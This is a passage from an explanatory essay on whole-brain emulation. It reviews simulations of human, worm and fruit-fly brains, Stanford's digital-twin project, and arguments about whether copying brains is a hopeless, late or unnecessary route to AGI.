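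The second scan, diffusion-weighted MRI, measures how water moves through the brain. Water moves more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, so the scan gives a rough estimate *d* of how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. Feng and colleagues turned these estimates into probabilities:

P(A → B) = d_AB / Σ_k d_Ak

The sum runs over all the voxels *k* that voxel A might connect to. If A's estimates are 6, 3 and 1 for three other voxels and zero for the rest, then 60% of its outgoing connections go to the first, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. The scan cannot show which neuron in A connects to which neuron in B, so the program picks them at random. It also draws the strength and delay of every synapse from normal distributions (bell curves).

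The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, arranged in a small circuit within each voxel. Random background input stands in for signals the model leaves out.

Storing 100 trillion synapses takes a great deal of memory, and Feng and colleagues found a way to regenerate them instead. A computer's random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. When a neuron spikes, the program can calculate a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other values, and use it to generate the same targets, strengths and delays each time, so it never has to save them. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

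The method works only because the synapses never change. If one strengthened with use, the program would have to store its new value. CerebroSim has no plasticity, and Feng and colleagues say biologists don't yet know enough to set the parameters of plasticity across a whole brain. The simulated brain is therefore one random draw from a set of statistics. A different seed would produce a different network that fits the scans equally well, and neither network would contain anybody's memories or skills.

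The simulation produces a record of which neurons fired and when. Feng and colleagues show this record for 5,638 neurons in a part of the cortex that processes touch, about one in every 15 million. They ran a healthy version and an epileptic one. Neurons in the healthy version fire fairly steadily, while excitatory neurons in the epileptic version fire in irregular clusters. Feng and colleagues don't compare either pattern with recordings from a person, and they acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

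The main phase of the run took about 48 minutes of computing. Feng and colleagues do not state how much simulated time it covered, so its speed relative to a real brain is unknown. The simulated brain performs no task. The team's achievement was to keep 86 billion simple neurons exchanging spikes across 11.2 million processor cores, which is a hard problem in computer engineering.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* may be easier to simulate faithfully, because it has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram was published long ago. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to build the whole animal in software. Its best-known product is a soft virtual body that crawls through simulated fluid, but a preset wave of muscle contractions moves the body, not a simulated nervous system.

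Researchers in Beijing got further in 2024 with a model called BAAIWorm. They simulated 136 of the worm's neurons, each with many compartments, and adjusted the synapses until the relationships between the neurons' activity resembled those in recordings. They then connected the neurons to a virtual body, which zigzagged towards food as real worms do. This closed the loop between sensing and movement, but only for one kind of behaviour and with fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

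The worm is harder to model than the fruit fly in two respects, even though the fly has several hundred times as many neurons. Most of the worm's neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of firing spikes, so the standard spiking models don't suit them. The worm also relies heavily on chemical signals that bypass the wiring between neurons.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

The clearest success in simulating a brain from its wiring map is a model of the fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They turned the first complete map of an adult fly's brain into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire units.

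As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they added almost nothing to the map. Every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* follows one rule:

w_ij = c × s_j × n_ij

Here *n_ij* is the number of synapses that the map shows between the two neurons. The sign *s_j* is +1 if neuron *j* excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had inferred each neuron's sign from the microscope images. Shiu's team set the constant *c* by trial and error and used the same value for the whole brain, so a neuron with 20 synapses onto a cell affects it twice as strongly as a neuron with 10.

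The team activated sensory neurons in the model and watched which other neurons began to fire. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then used light to activate neurons in living flies that the model predicted would trigger this movement, and the flies extended the proboscis. The model also correctly predicted how different tastes interact, such as bitterness suppressing the response to sugar. When the team activated simulated touch sensors in the antennae, the activity spread to a circuit that earlier experiments had linked to cleaning the antennae.

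These results are impressive for a model with one fitted number, and they are evidence against the view that a connectome is useless without detailed data on every cell. But the tests mainly concerned feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes, in which a signal passes from sensor to muscle through a few layers of cells. Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, has claimed that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a launch statement that Human Progress reprinted. Given the narrow tests, that figure doesn't describe fly behaviour in general. A real fly also responds differently to sugar when it is full, whereas the model doesn't include hunger and always responds the same way.

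The fly may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. A model that sets its connection strengths from synapse counts should work best where evolution has fixed the circuit.

Another 2024 model combined a connectome with machine learning. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They trained the values that the wiring doesn't specify, such as time constants and synaptic strengths, until the network could detect movement in videos. The training used no recordings from flies, but The Transmitter reports that the model accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to which visual stimuli. This is probably the best evidence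 so far that training can fill some of the gaps in a wiring map and still produce something close to the animal's own solution, although it helped that the team knew what the circuit was for.

### Giving the fly a body

The San Francisco company Eon Systems combined these two models with a virtual body in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours for the first time. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, walks on and eats.

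Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest than the launch. The simulation runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons; for example, food touching a leg activates taste cells. The program then runs Shiu's brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain, and translates it into simple instructions such as turn, walk forward or groom. Separate controllers convert these instructions into leg movements for 15 milliseconds, and the body's new position changes what the fly senses.

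The walking itself comes from those controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate the gait of real flies and Eon modified slightly. The company compares its command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict the car's movement without simulating the engine. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows how much the brain model leaves to other software. In a real fly, the nerve cord coordinates much of the legs' movement, and Eon's model doesn't include one.

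Eon Systems lists further limits. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the virtual fly uses only a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of these affects the body. The visual model is connected, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are mostly missing.

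The sharpest criticism came from an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. Within about two weeks of Eon's announcement, the team released a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body with the nervous system of a worm. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, rewarding it for matching the gait of real flies. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The worm's wiring supplied only a varied stream of activity that the trained network could turn into a walk, and nothing specific to worms or flies.

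In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network attached to the body in this way might generate a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested using a model with randomly connected neurons as a control. Shiu partly conceded the point, saying that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

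The criticism holds for the walking, which shows almost nothing about the brain model. It applies less to the fly's choice of what to do. Dust leads to grooming and sugar to feeding because the model copies the real wiring from the dust and sugar sensors to the command neurons, and a random network would be unlikely to have the same connections. But Shiu's model had already shown both responses without a body, so adding one made the result easier to see but gave little further evidence that the brain model is accurate.

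Cowley's control is worth running on every model of this kind, and the results sometimes support using the connectome. Another group trained a network laid out like the fly's wiring to make a virtual fly walk, turn and fly, and compared it with rewired and random networks. The network with the real layout learned faster and made smaller errors. A fly's wiring therefore seems to be a useful starting point for controlling a fly's body, even though the network still has to be trained.

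### The male fly and its video games

The male fly map includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacks. An early version of the map's paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the fly's neurons into 11,691 types. It is the first map to join a male fly's brain to its nerve cord, though an earlier map had already done this for another fly. That earlier map was published in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

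Mineault thinks the nerve cord could be a "game changer" for simulation. Within days of the male map's full publication in September 2026, hobbyists were posting videos of the fly's brain playing games, including the shooter Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Gizmodo (2026) describes a video of the fly playing Super Mario 64, in which Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Playing a game requires a full loop in which the picture on the screen excites the fly's visual neurons realistically, the activity passes through the connectome, and the motor neurons produce a sensible response. Mineault looked at the demos whose code was available and found that most lack this loop. The Beat Saber demo's creator said that it had learned one song too closely, in effect memorising a sequence of moves, and failed on others because it barely used the visual input.

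Other projects attach a trainable network to the connectome, and the network learns to turn neural activity into button presses, which is how the digital sphinx walked. Some go further and train the connectome itself, using the standard method for artificial networks to adjust the strengths of its connections until the game score improves. In both cases the skill comes from the training, and Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point". A simple test would be to shuffle the fly's wiring, train again, and see whether the shuffled version plays just as well, which would show that the fly's specific wiring had contributed nothing to the skill.

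Mineault still welcomes the demos as a way to interest people in the science, and adds that some hobbyists are trying more realistic kinds of learning. But Mineault thinks that getting an intact connectome to run a full loop from sensation to movement remains a research problem.

### A digital twin of the human brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which plans to model the brain from recordings alone, without data on its wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train a large neural network. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports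 that the team is still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

The network would predict how a brain responds to a sight, a sound, a task or a treatment. It would not represent individual neurons, so it is more like a language model than CerebroSim. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life. In the first round, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced.

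Each participant will use two scanners. A very strong functional MRI machine locates brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow. A helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields follows activity by the millisecond but is poor at locating it. The team's boldest idea is that a model forced to match both scans and the person's behaviour will become more detailed than either scan. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls this a hypothesis and hopes the result will rival recordings from inside the skull.

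Similar models already work on a smaller scale. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces TRIBE v2, a Meta model trained on over 1,000 hours of functional MRI from 720 people. That is about an hour and a half per person, while Stanford plans an average of 140 hours. TRIBE v2 predicts responses to new stimuli and in new people several times more accurately than older methods. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an earlier model from Stanford researchers and their collaborators that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images.

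However, the mouse model learned from recordings of individual neurons, and the human model will have none. This is the main reason to doubt the hypothesis about added detail. Suppose a cubic millimetre contains 50,000 neurons and 500 of them fire. If a different 500 had fired, both scanners could have measured nearly the same signal. Combining the scans rules out some patterns, and behaviour rules out a few more, but an enormous number remain. The model could produce a plausible pattern with no sign that it was the real one. The team could check by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

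The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. A network can predict well and still be as hard to understand as the brain. In medicine, an accurate prediction would be valuable even without an explanation. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor on the project, wants to know where to stimulate a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state.

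### Learning a new task

As far as published work shows, no simulation of a whole brain built from an animal's wiring has learned a new task the way the animal does. A fruit fly, for example, learns to avoid an odour after getting an electric shock while smelling it.

Hobbyists have had simulated fly brains play video games. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) comments on a test in which the male fly's connectome played Pong and did not improve. Downes suggests that fly brains may be incapable of learning Pong, so this one amateur attempt is weak evidence about the connectome. The developer of the Doom demo, quoted by Gizmodo, stimulates two of the fly's dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage. In a living fly, neurons of this kind signal punishment by changing the strength of nearby synapses, but in a simulation those strengths stay fixed unless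 the modeller adds a rule for changing them.

Some models of parts of the brain have learned from experience. In 2013 Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi built a spiking model of the cerebellum with about 100,000 neurons, whose synapses changed with experience. It learned to time a robot's swing so that the bat hit a ball. In 2012 a team at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million spiking neurons that could perform eight tasks. In one of them, it learned from rewards which of several options to choose. The team divided Spaun into parts that correspond to regions of the brain, but calculated most of the connections from the functions they wanted each part to perform.

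## Is brain simulation hopeless as a route to AGI?

Brain simulation has so far been slow and difficult. A critic who calls it hopeless needs a reason to think that the difficulties will last or that success would make no difference to AGI.

### Ignorance of the brain

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, gives beginners the simplest argument against brain simulation as a route to AGI. As computers got faster, some researchers hoped that enough simulated neurons would add up to an intelligent system. Ng says this didn't happen because the units in artificial networks are far simpler than real neurons, and because scientists have almost no idea how the brain works, or even how a single neuron turns its inputs into outputs. He concludes that this path would be extremely difficult.

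The first reason is true, but it explains only why a large artificial network is not a simulated brain. Modellers already have more realistic models of neurons, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

The second reason conflates not knowing how a brain produces thought with not knowing how its parts behave. Someone copying a brain may not need the first kind of knowledge, but does need the second. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, biophysicists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds and seconds. They know much less about how neurons change over hours and days, and their models of these changes reproduce only what happens under particular laboratory conditions. The slow changes are also sensitive to chemistry. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory formation, as does lack of sleep. By contrast, people who lose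 a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore behave normally at first and then gradually change, like a person on long-term medication.

Ng's argument is a good reason to expect emulation to come late. It cannot show that emulation is impossible, because research reduces ignorance.

### Copying without understanding

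Defenders of emulation reply that copying a brain requires understanding only its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom built their roadmap on this idea, and Robin Hanson argues for it at more length in *The Age of Em*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, quotes from Hanson's argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023).

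Hanson claims that evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably. In a reliable signal processor, the physical quantities that carry signals are largely isolated from its other processes. Most of what happens in a brain cell should therefore rarely affect its signals, so a model can leave it out. Hanson points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without reproducing the organs they replace. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, anyone who can emulate every cell can emulate the whole brain.

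This argues that emulation is possible but implies little about when. Hanson allows up to a thousand years for scientists to understand the cells well enough. Elsewhere, Hanson more boldly told World Transformed, a website about the future, that emulation "will likely be the route to broadly capable artificial intelligence".

Byrnes doubts that the signals are so well isolated. One of the eight examples concerns the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin when a mother suckles her young. These neurons fire together every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin makes the milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but a working model still took decades. In the model, published in 2008, the neurons release two chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through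 the tissue without crossing any synapse.

Another example is taste. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food in future, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A new taste appears to set off two molecular changes in certain cortical neurons. Both begin within half an hour, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data.

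The list also includes a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and a large family of receptors that set off chains of reactions inside the cell, which can alter almost anything about it over almost any length of time. Byrnes argues that modellers who don't know what a part is for cannot tell whether a mismatch between model and brain is harmless or makes the simulation fail, or where to look for what is missing. He therefore expects emulation to require reverse engineering, in which researchers work out what each circuit does and then go back to measure whatever the first scan missed.

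#### A circuit that used its surroundings

An experiment from electronics tests Hanson's claim about isolation. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit, which he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, giving a high voltage for one and zero for the other. The task would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided none. The circuit could use only 100 logic cells, and each reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time.

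A program created 50 random designs and tested each one on a real chip. It then bred the next 50 from the better designs, with about three random changes in each. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed by fixing the others at constant values. It needed only 32 (Byrnes gives the number as 37). Several of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Later attempts to simulate the circuit, and to rebuild it from separate components, failed even though Thompson had a complete wiring diagram.

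This is less damaging to emulation than it seems. The circuit evolved on one patch of one chip, at temperatures that varied by only 10°C, so it could exploit quirks of that patch. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. He proposed breeding sturdier circuits by testing every design on about ten chips, at different temperatures and voltages. Natural selection tests brains in a similar way, because the same genes have to build a working brain in many different bodies. That should weed out mechanisms that depend on quirks of a single brain, as Hanson's argument requires. But it would not weed out strange mechanisms that develop reliably in every animal, such as Byrnes's examples.

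So copying a brain without understanding how the whole works is still possible in principle, but it would take far more measurement than Hanson's account suggests. Emulation would therefore arrive later and cost more.

### Tangled mechanisms, simple functions

An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), uses the same kind of evidence to argue that emulation is unnecessary:

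1. Evolution uses whatever works, including the side effects of its components, so people may never be able to explain in detail how some brain circuits work.
2. If a circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and why it helps, and write ordinary code that does the same.
3. AGI needs the useful functions and not the biological mechanisms behind them.
4. Engineers can therefore build AGI on the brain's principles without emulating a brain.

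Byrnes's best example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have established its wiring diagram and studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. (Byrnes takes this from a history of neuroscience and admits to not having checked its references.) What the ganglion produces, however, is a rhythm, and Byrnes says that one line of Python can produce a rhythm too. In mathematical form, such a line might be:

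y(t) = sin(2π(t/T − φ))

Here *T* is the length of one cycle, and *φ* sets when a particular group of muscles contracts. Chemicals in the animal's body can speed up a living ganglion or silence it, but a programmer could imitate that by letting *T* and the size of the wave vary. Thompson's circuit is just as easy to replace. A program with a clock could measure the time from one rise of the signal to the next and check whether it was longer than half a millisecond.

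The second premise is the doubtful one. Both examples are easy to replace because their functions can be written in one line. Nobody can write down an equation for general intelligence, although people can recognise it when they see it.

Byrnes would answer that engineers need to specify only how the brain learns, and can leave the rest to learning. On this view, the neocortex, the large outer layer of the human brain, is a fairly uniform machine that finds patterns, builds a model to predict what will happen, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. Any trick that makes it better at this must help for some reason that people could state. Ng has a similar hope, based on experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from an animal's eyes to the part of its brain that normally handles sound, and that part learned to see. Genetics also provides some support. Byrnes points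 out that humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to build the entire body, and infers that the brain's algorithms have at most a few thousand distinct functional parts, which is a lot to reverse-engineer but far fewer than the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

Byrnes makes an exception for instincts, which depend on older structures such as the brainstem. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 would have survived without any tidy explanation. Byrnes therefore expects human intelligence to be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Any detail of the worm could be an accident, or could help with some event that happens once in five generations, whereas human intelligence is a known set of abilities, so researchers know what they are trying to explain. If this is right, forty years of trouble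 with *C. elegans* is weak evidence about AGI. But Byrnes offers little proof that the neocortex is so orderly, and describes the belief that this route will lead to AGI within a few decades as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

#### Two examples that events have overtaken

Byrnes also gave two examples of the inscrutable from mathematics, the Busy Beaver numbers and the Riemann hypothesis. The *n*th Busy Beaver number is the most marks that a simple computer with *n* internal states can write before it stops, not counting programs that run forever. In 2020 even the fifth was unknown, because nobody could tell whether certain tiny programs would ever stop. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The Riemann hypothesis describes a pattern in where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians had failed to explain in 150 years. A proof found with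 the help of AI settled it in November 2026.

This hardly affects Byrnes's conclusion, which only requires functions to be easier to work out than mechanisms. Byrnes had expected the Riemann pattern to have an explanation. A stronger version of the Busy Beaver example also still holds, because no proof from the standard axioms of mathematics can establish the number for 1,919 states or more.

The first premise does get weaker, though. Byrnes claimed only that some of the brain's mechanisms are inscrutable for practical purposes, and that depends on who is trying to understand them. AI has now helped settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 150 years. It might also help with the stomatogastric ganglion, but the comparison is optimistic, because AI can test a mathematical idea by calculating, while testing a biological one often means waiting for someone to measure living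 tissue.

### Spillover from partial success

Another argument is that even if emulation research goes well, it would lead to usable AI before the first complete emulation, making emulation redundant as a route to AGI. Long before researchers can reproduce a whole brain, they would learn how some of its circuits learn, remember or plan. An emulation needs every important part of the brain, but an AI company could use the first few findings and fill the gaps with ordinary training, because its product doesn't have to match anybody's brain.

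This supports the "unnecessary" claim, though oddly, since brain research would still have led to AGI. Schons presents the same prospect as a benefit, describing emulations as tools for studying "the computational solutions nature has arrived at" so that engineers can use those solutions elsewhere.

How much AI developers can learn from brain emulation depends on how the emulation works. Byrnes imagines a perfect copy of one person, stored in a file that nobody can interpret and that breaks if anyone changes it. AI companies could borrow almost nothing from such a copy. Byrnes wishes it were feasible but thinks that emulation will require reverse engineering the brain. That would produce many reusable ideas, and in that case Byrnes expects AI built on the same principles to follow the first emulation within a couple of years, if it hasn't come earlier. The two objections therefore reinforce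 each other, because the more understanding an emulation needs, the more likely someone is to use that understanding to build AI first.

There is little sign yet that emulation research is speeding up AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation now would bring AGI forward by about a day. The figure is a rough guess, but it fits the field's results so far. A wiring map with fixed connections lacks the rules for learning, which an AI company would want most. The spillover argument will matter only if emulation research starts to succeed.

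Some people who worry about AI safety oppose emulation research altogether. They fear that its partial results would speed up the development of AI that has the brain's abilities without human values. In giving this reason not to fund the research, they assume that it is far from hopeless.

### Is emulation mathematically impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the boldest claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). In shortened form it runs:

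1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a human is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
2. This system is complex, in a technical sense. Its behaviour depends on more than its last few states, and averaging over time or space loses information about it.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to predict them.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

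Anyone who thinks brain simulation is hopeless but expects another route to succeed has to reject the first premise, as Rapaport does. He describes AI as an investigation of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, which doesn't require copying the brain. In his view, AGI has to simulate human thought but not emulate it. It also doesn't have to match any particular person, because people differ widely in intelligence and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith treat the brain and intelligence as the same thing, but whether intelligence needs a brain is one of the questions AI research is meant to answer.

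The second and third premises could still make emulation impossible, even if AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this can be proved because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith show that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems exactly, but they then cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no new mathematics will do so, which doesn't establish a mathematical impossibility.

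They also argue that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from reality. If a model starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every 10 milliseconds, it will be as large as the signal after 20 doublings, or a fifth of a second. But a real brain disturbed by one part in a million would diverge just as quickly from what it would otherwise have done, and it would still be the same person's brain. An emulation has to behave as that person might, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what the original will do. Similarly, weather models can produce realistic storms without predicting the weather on a given day next year.

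Landgrebe and Smith are also too quick to declare things impossible. They write that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, but language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

### Would a copied brain want anything?

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues more carefully against the promise that emulation needs only better scanning and bigger computers, with no conceptual breakthrough. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, estimated in 2014 a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064. Mandelbaum thinks such forecasts depend on the wiring diagram capturing nearly everything that matters about a mind.

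He doubts that it does, because drugs and hormones can make people calm, excited or aggressive without changing their wiring. Supporters of emulation can add the chemistry to their models, but the lower the level they have to copy, the more they have to measure, and the less emulation looks like the easy option. If emulation requires copying every molecule, Mandelbaum considers it unfeasible even in the medium to long term. This adds a good argument for "too late".

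His other doubt concerns consciousness. Two of the leading theories define it by what mental states do. A state is conscious on one theory if the mind has a thought about it, and on the other if many processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it at once. A software copy could meet either condition. On a third theory, which Mandelbaum calls biological, consciousness depends on the brain's specific material, so a software copy would feel nothing.

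That would matter for AGI only if intelligence requires feelings, and Mandelbaum argues that it might. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and without wants, a copied mind would have no reason to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action.

Mandelbaum treats an incomplete model and a model without feelings as the same failure. A model that leaves out dopamine might well lack drive, but a complete one would include whatever brain processes make a person get up and work on a problem. The simulated person would therefore work on the problem too, whether or not it felt anything. To avoid this conclusion, Mandelbaum would have to show that feelings affect behaviour in a way no computation could reproduce, but he assumes for the sake of argument that all events in neurons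 are computable. His doubts about consciousness are serious for people who hope to live on as software, but they don't show that an emulation would be unable to think.

### Emulation as a hedge

Defenders can treat emulation as insurance without claiming that it will come first. They can argue that it would help if other routes to AGI stall, because the brain is a design that certainly works, or if those routes turn out to be dangerous, because a copy of a trustworthy person would start with human values. They can also point out that AI may do much of the work that now makes emulation slow.

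The last point is plausible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that with the help of superintelligent AI, a human emulation would take at least about six months, and more likely over a year. Much of the remaining delay is biological. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and preparing and scanning the human brain would also take two to four. AI could therefore make emulation possible before the end of the century, but emulation would not be a route to AGI, because in this scenario AGI already exists.

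Emulation has several problems as insurance against dangerous AI, including its price. The memo's central estimate is that an emulation would need 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at about $2 per chip. It might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

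An emulation might also be hard to trust. Small chemical changes can alter a person's character, so an imperfect copy of someone trustworthy might be "effectively drunk or insane". And if emulation requires reverse engineering, others could take the design and change it. Byrnes imagines someone building a version with ten times as many cortical neurons and replacing all its natural drives with a desire to maximise a company's share price.

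The memo concludes that emulations could reduce the danger only if governments halted AI development for long enough to build and use them. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful at 10%, and the chance that a halt would then be politically possible also at 10%, which gives a 1% chance of both. These are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Companies that could build cheaper and more capable AI would be unlikely to wait for emulations unless they were forced to.

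The memo assumes that AGI will arrive within 20 years, so it doesn't estimate the value of brain simulation as a backup. A backup would be worth much more if progress elsewhere stopped for several decades. The first step, mapping a human connectome, would also be useful whoever is right about the later steps. Byrnes wants a connectome as much as the people who hope to copy brains without understanding them do, and he expects it to be the slowest and most expensive part of either plan.

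### How far the arguments get

None of these arguments shows that brain emulation is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it is, but they offer no proof, and a critic who expects AGI by another route cannot accept their first premise.

The case for "too late" is much better. Ng's version is too general to be very convincing alone, since people have often built things before they fully understood them. Byrnes's examples and Mandelbaum's point about chemistry are more convincing because they identify specific things that a wiring map leaves out. AI could shorten the delay considerably, but for emulation to arrive first, AI would have to speed it up more than its own development. Nothing in these arguments suggests that it will.

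Of the three claims, "unnecessary" is the most important for AGI and the hardest to establish by argument. The spillover argument makes it likely that a successful emulation programme would lead to another kind of AGI before it was finished. Byrnes's case is broader, since it would apply even if emulation research never got far, but it depends on general intelligence being more like a rhythm than like an instinct. Studying crabs can't settle whether it is, and the most direct test is to try to build the function without the mechanism.

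## Why might there be many shortcuts to AGI?

### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers have often matched what an animal can do without copying the animal. Tyler uses this record to argue against emulation in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. Birds proved that flight was possible, but nobody learned to fly by scanning a bird, and jets and helicopters look little like birds. Solar panels are not much like leaves, nor submarines like fish, and nobody makes water filters by scanning kidneys. Tyler would therefore find it very strange if machine intelligence turned out to be much like human intelligence. Tyler accepts studying the brain for clues and objects only to copying it whole.

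Tyler also points out that emulation has no uses until it works, which makes it hard to fund. Other kinds of AI don't have this problem, since speech recognition and machine translation were earning money long before anyone called a computer program AGI.

The kidney example is weaker than it looks, because a water filter does only part of a kidney's job. Kidneys also balance the salts in the blood and release hormones. A dialysis machine replaces more of their work, but patients typically need it for about four hours, three times a week, and it makes no hormones. Engineers do best without copying nature when they need only one function. Tyler also lists only things that people have managed to build. A fairer list would include nuclear fusion. We know fusion works because it powers the stars, and physicists have known for decades what temperatures and densities it requires, but nobody yet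 runs a commercial fusion power station.

#### Why a complex brain is weak evidence

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a narrower and stronger conclusion from flight in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He responds to people who say that powerful AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that the brain would look the same even if they were wrong and a simple artificial network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for powerful AI.

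A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution favours clever circuits that do more with fewer cells. It also favours instincts over learning, because a childhood ten times longer would give predators ten times as many chances to attack. Fine-tuning takes almost nothing extra, since evolution tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may not even make it more capable. An animal born with a blank brain might learn to want something other than children, so many instincts may exist to keep animals reproducing. Evolved designs also tend to be hard to understand, even when a simple design would do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, few people who watched buzzards soar without flapping realised that air can rise.

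If the brain would be complex whether AGI is easy or hard, its complexity is only weak evidence about how hard AGI is. Suppose a complex brain is 95% likely if AGI is easy and 99% likely if it is hard. Someone who starts out 50% confident that AGI is hard should become only 51% confident after learning that the brain is complex.

#### Power in place of skill

Kokotajlo also uses flight to argue that brute force can replace insight. Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle to powered flight had been the engine's power for its weight, then had a research assistant collect data on historical engines. The guess was right, as aeroplanes appeared at about the time that engines caught up with bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade of the first flight, while skill and experiment determined who made it.

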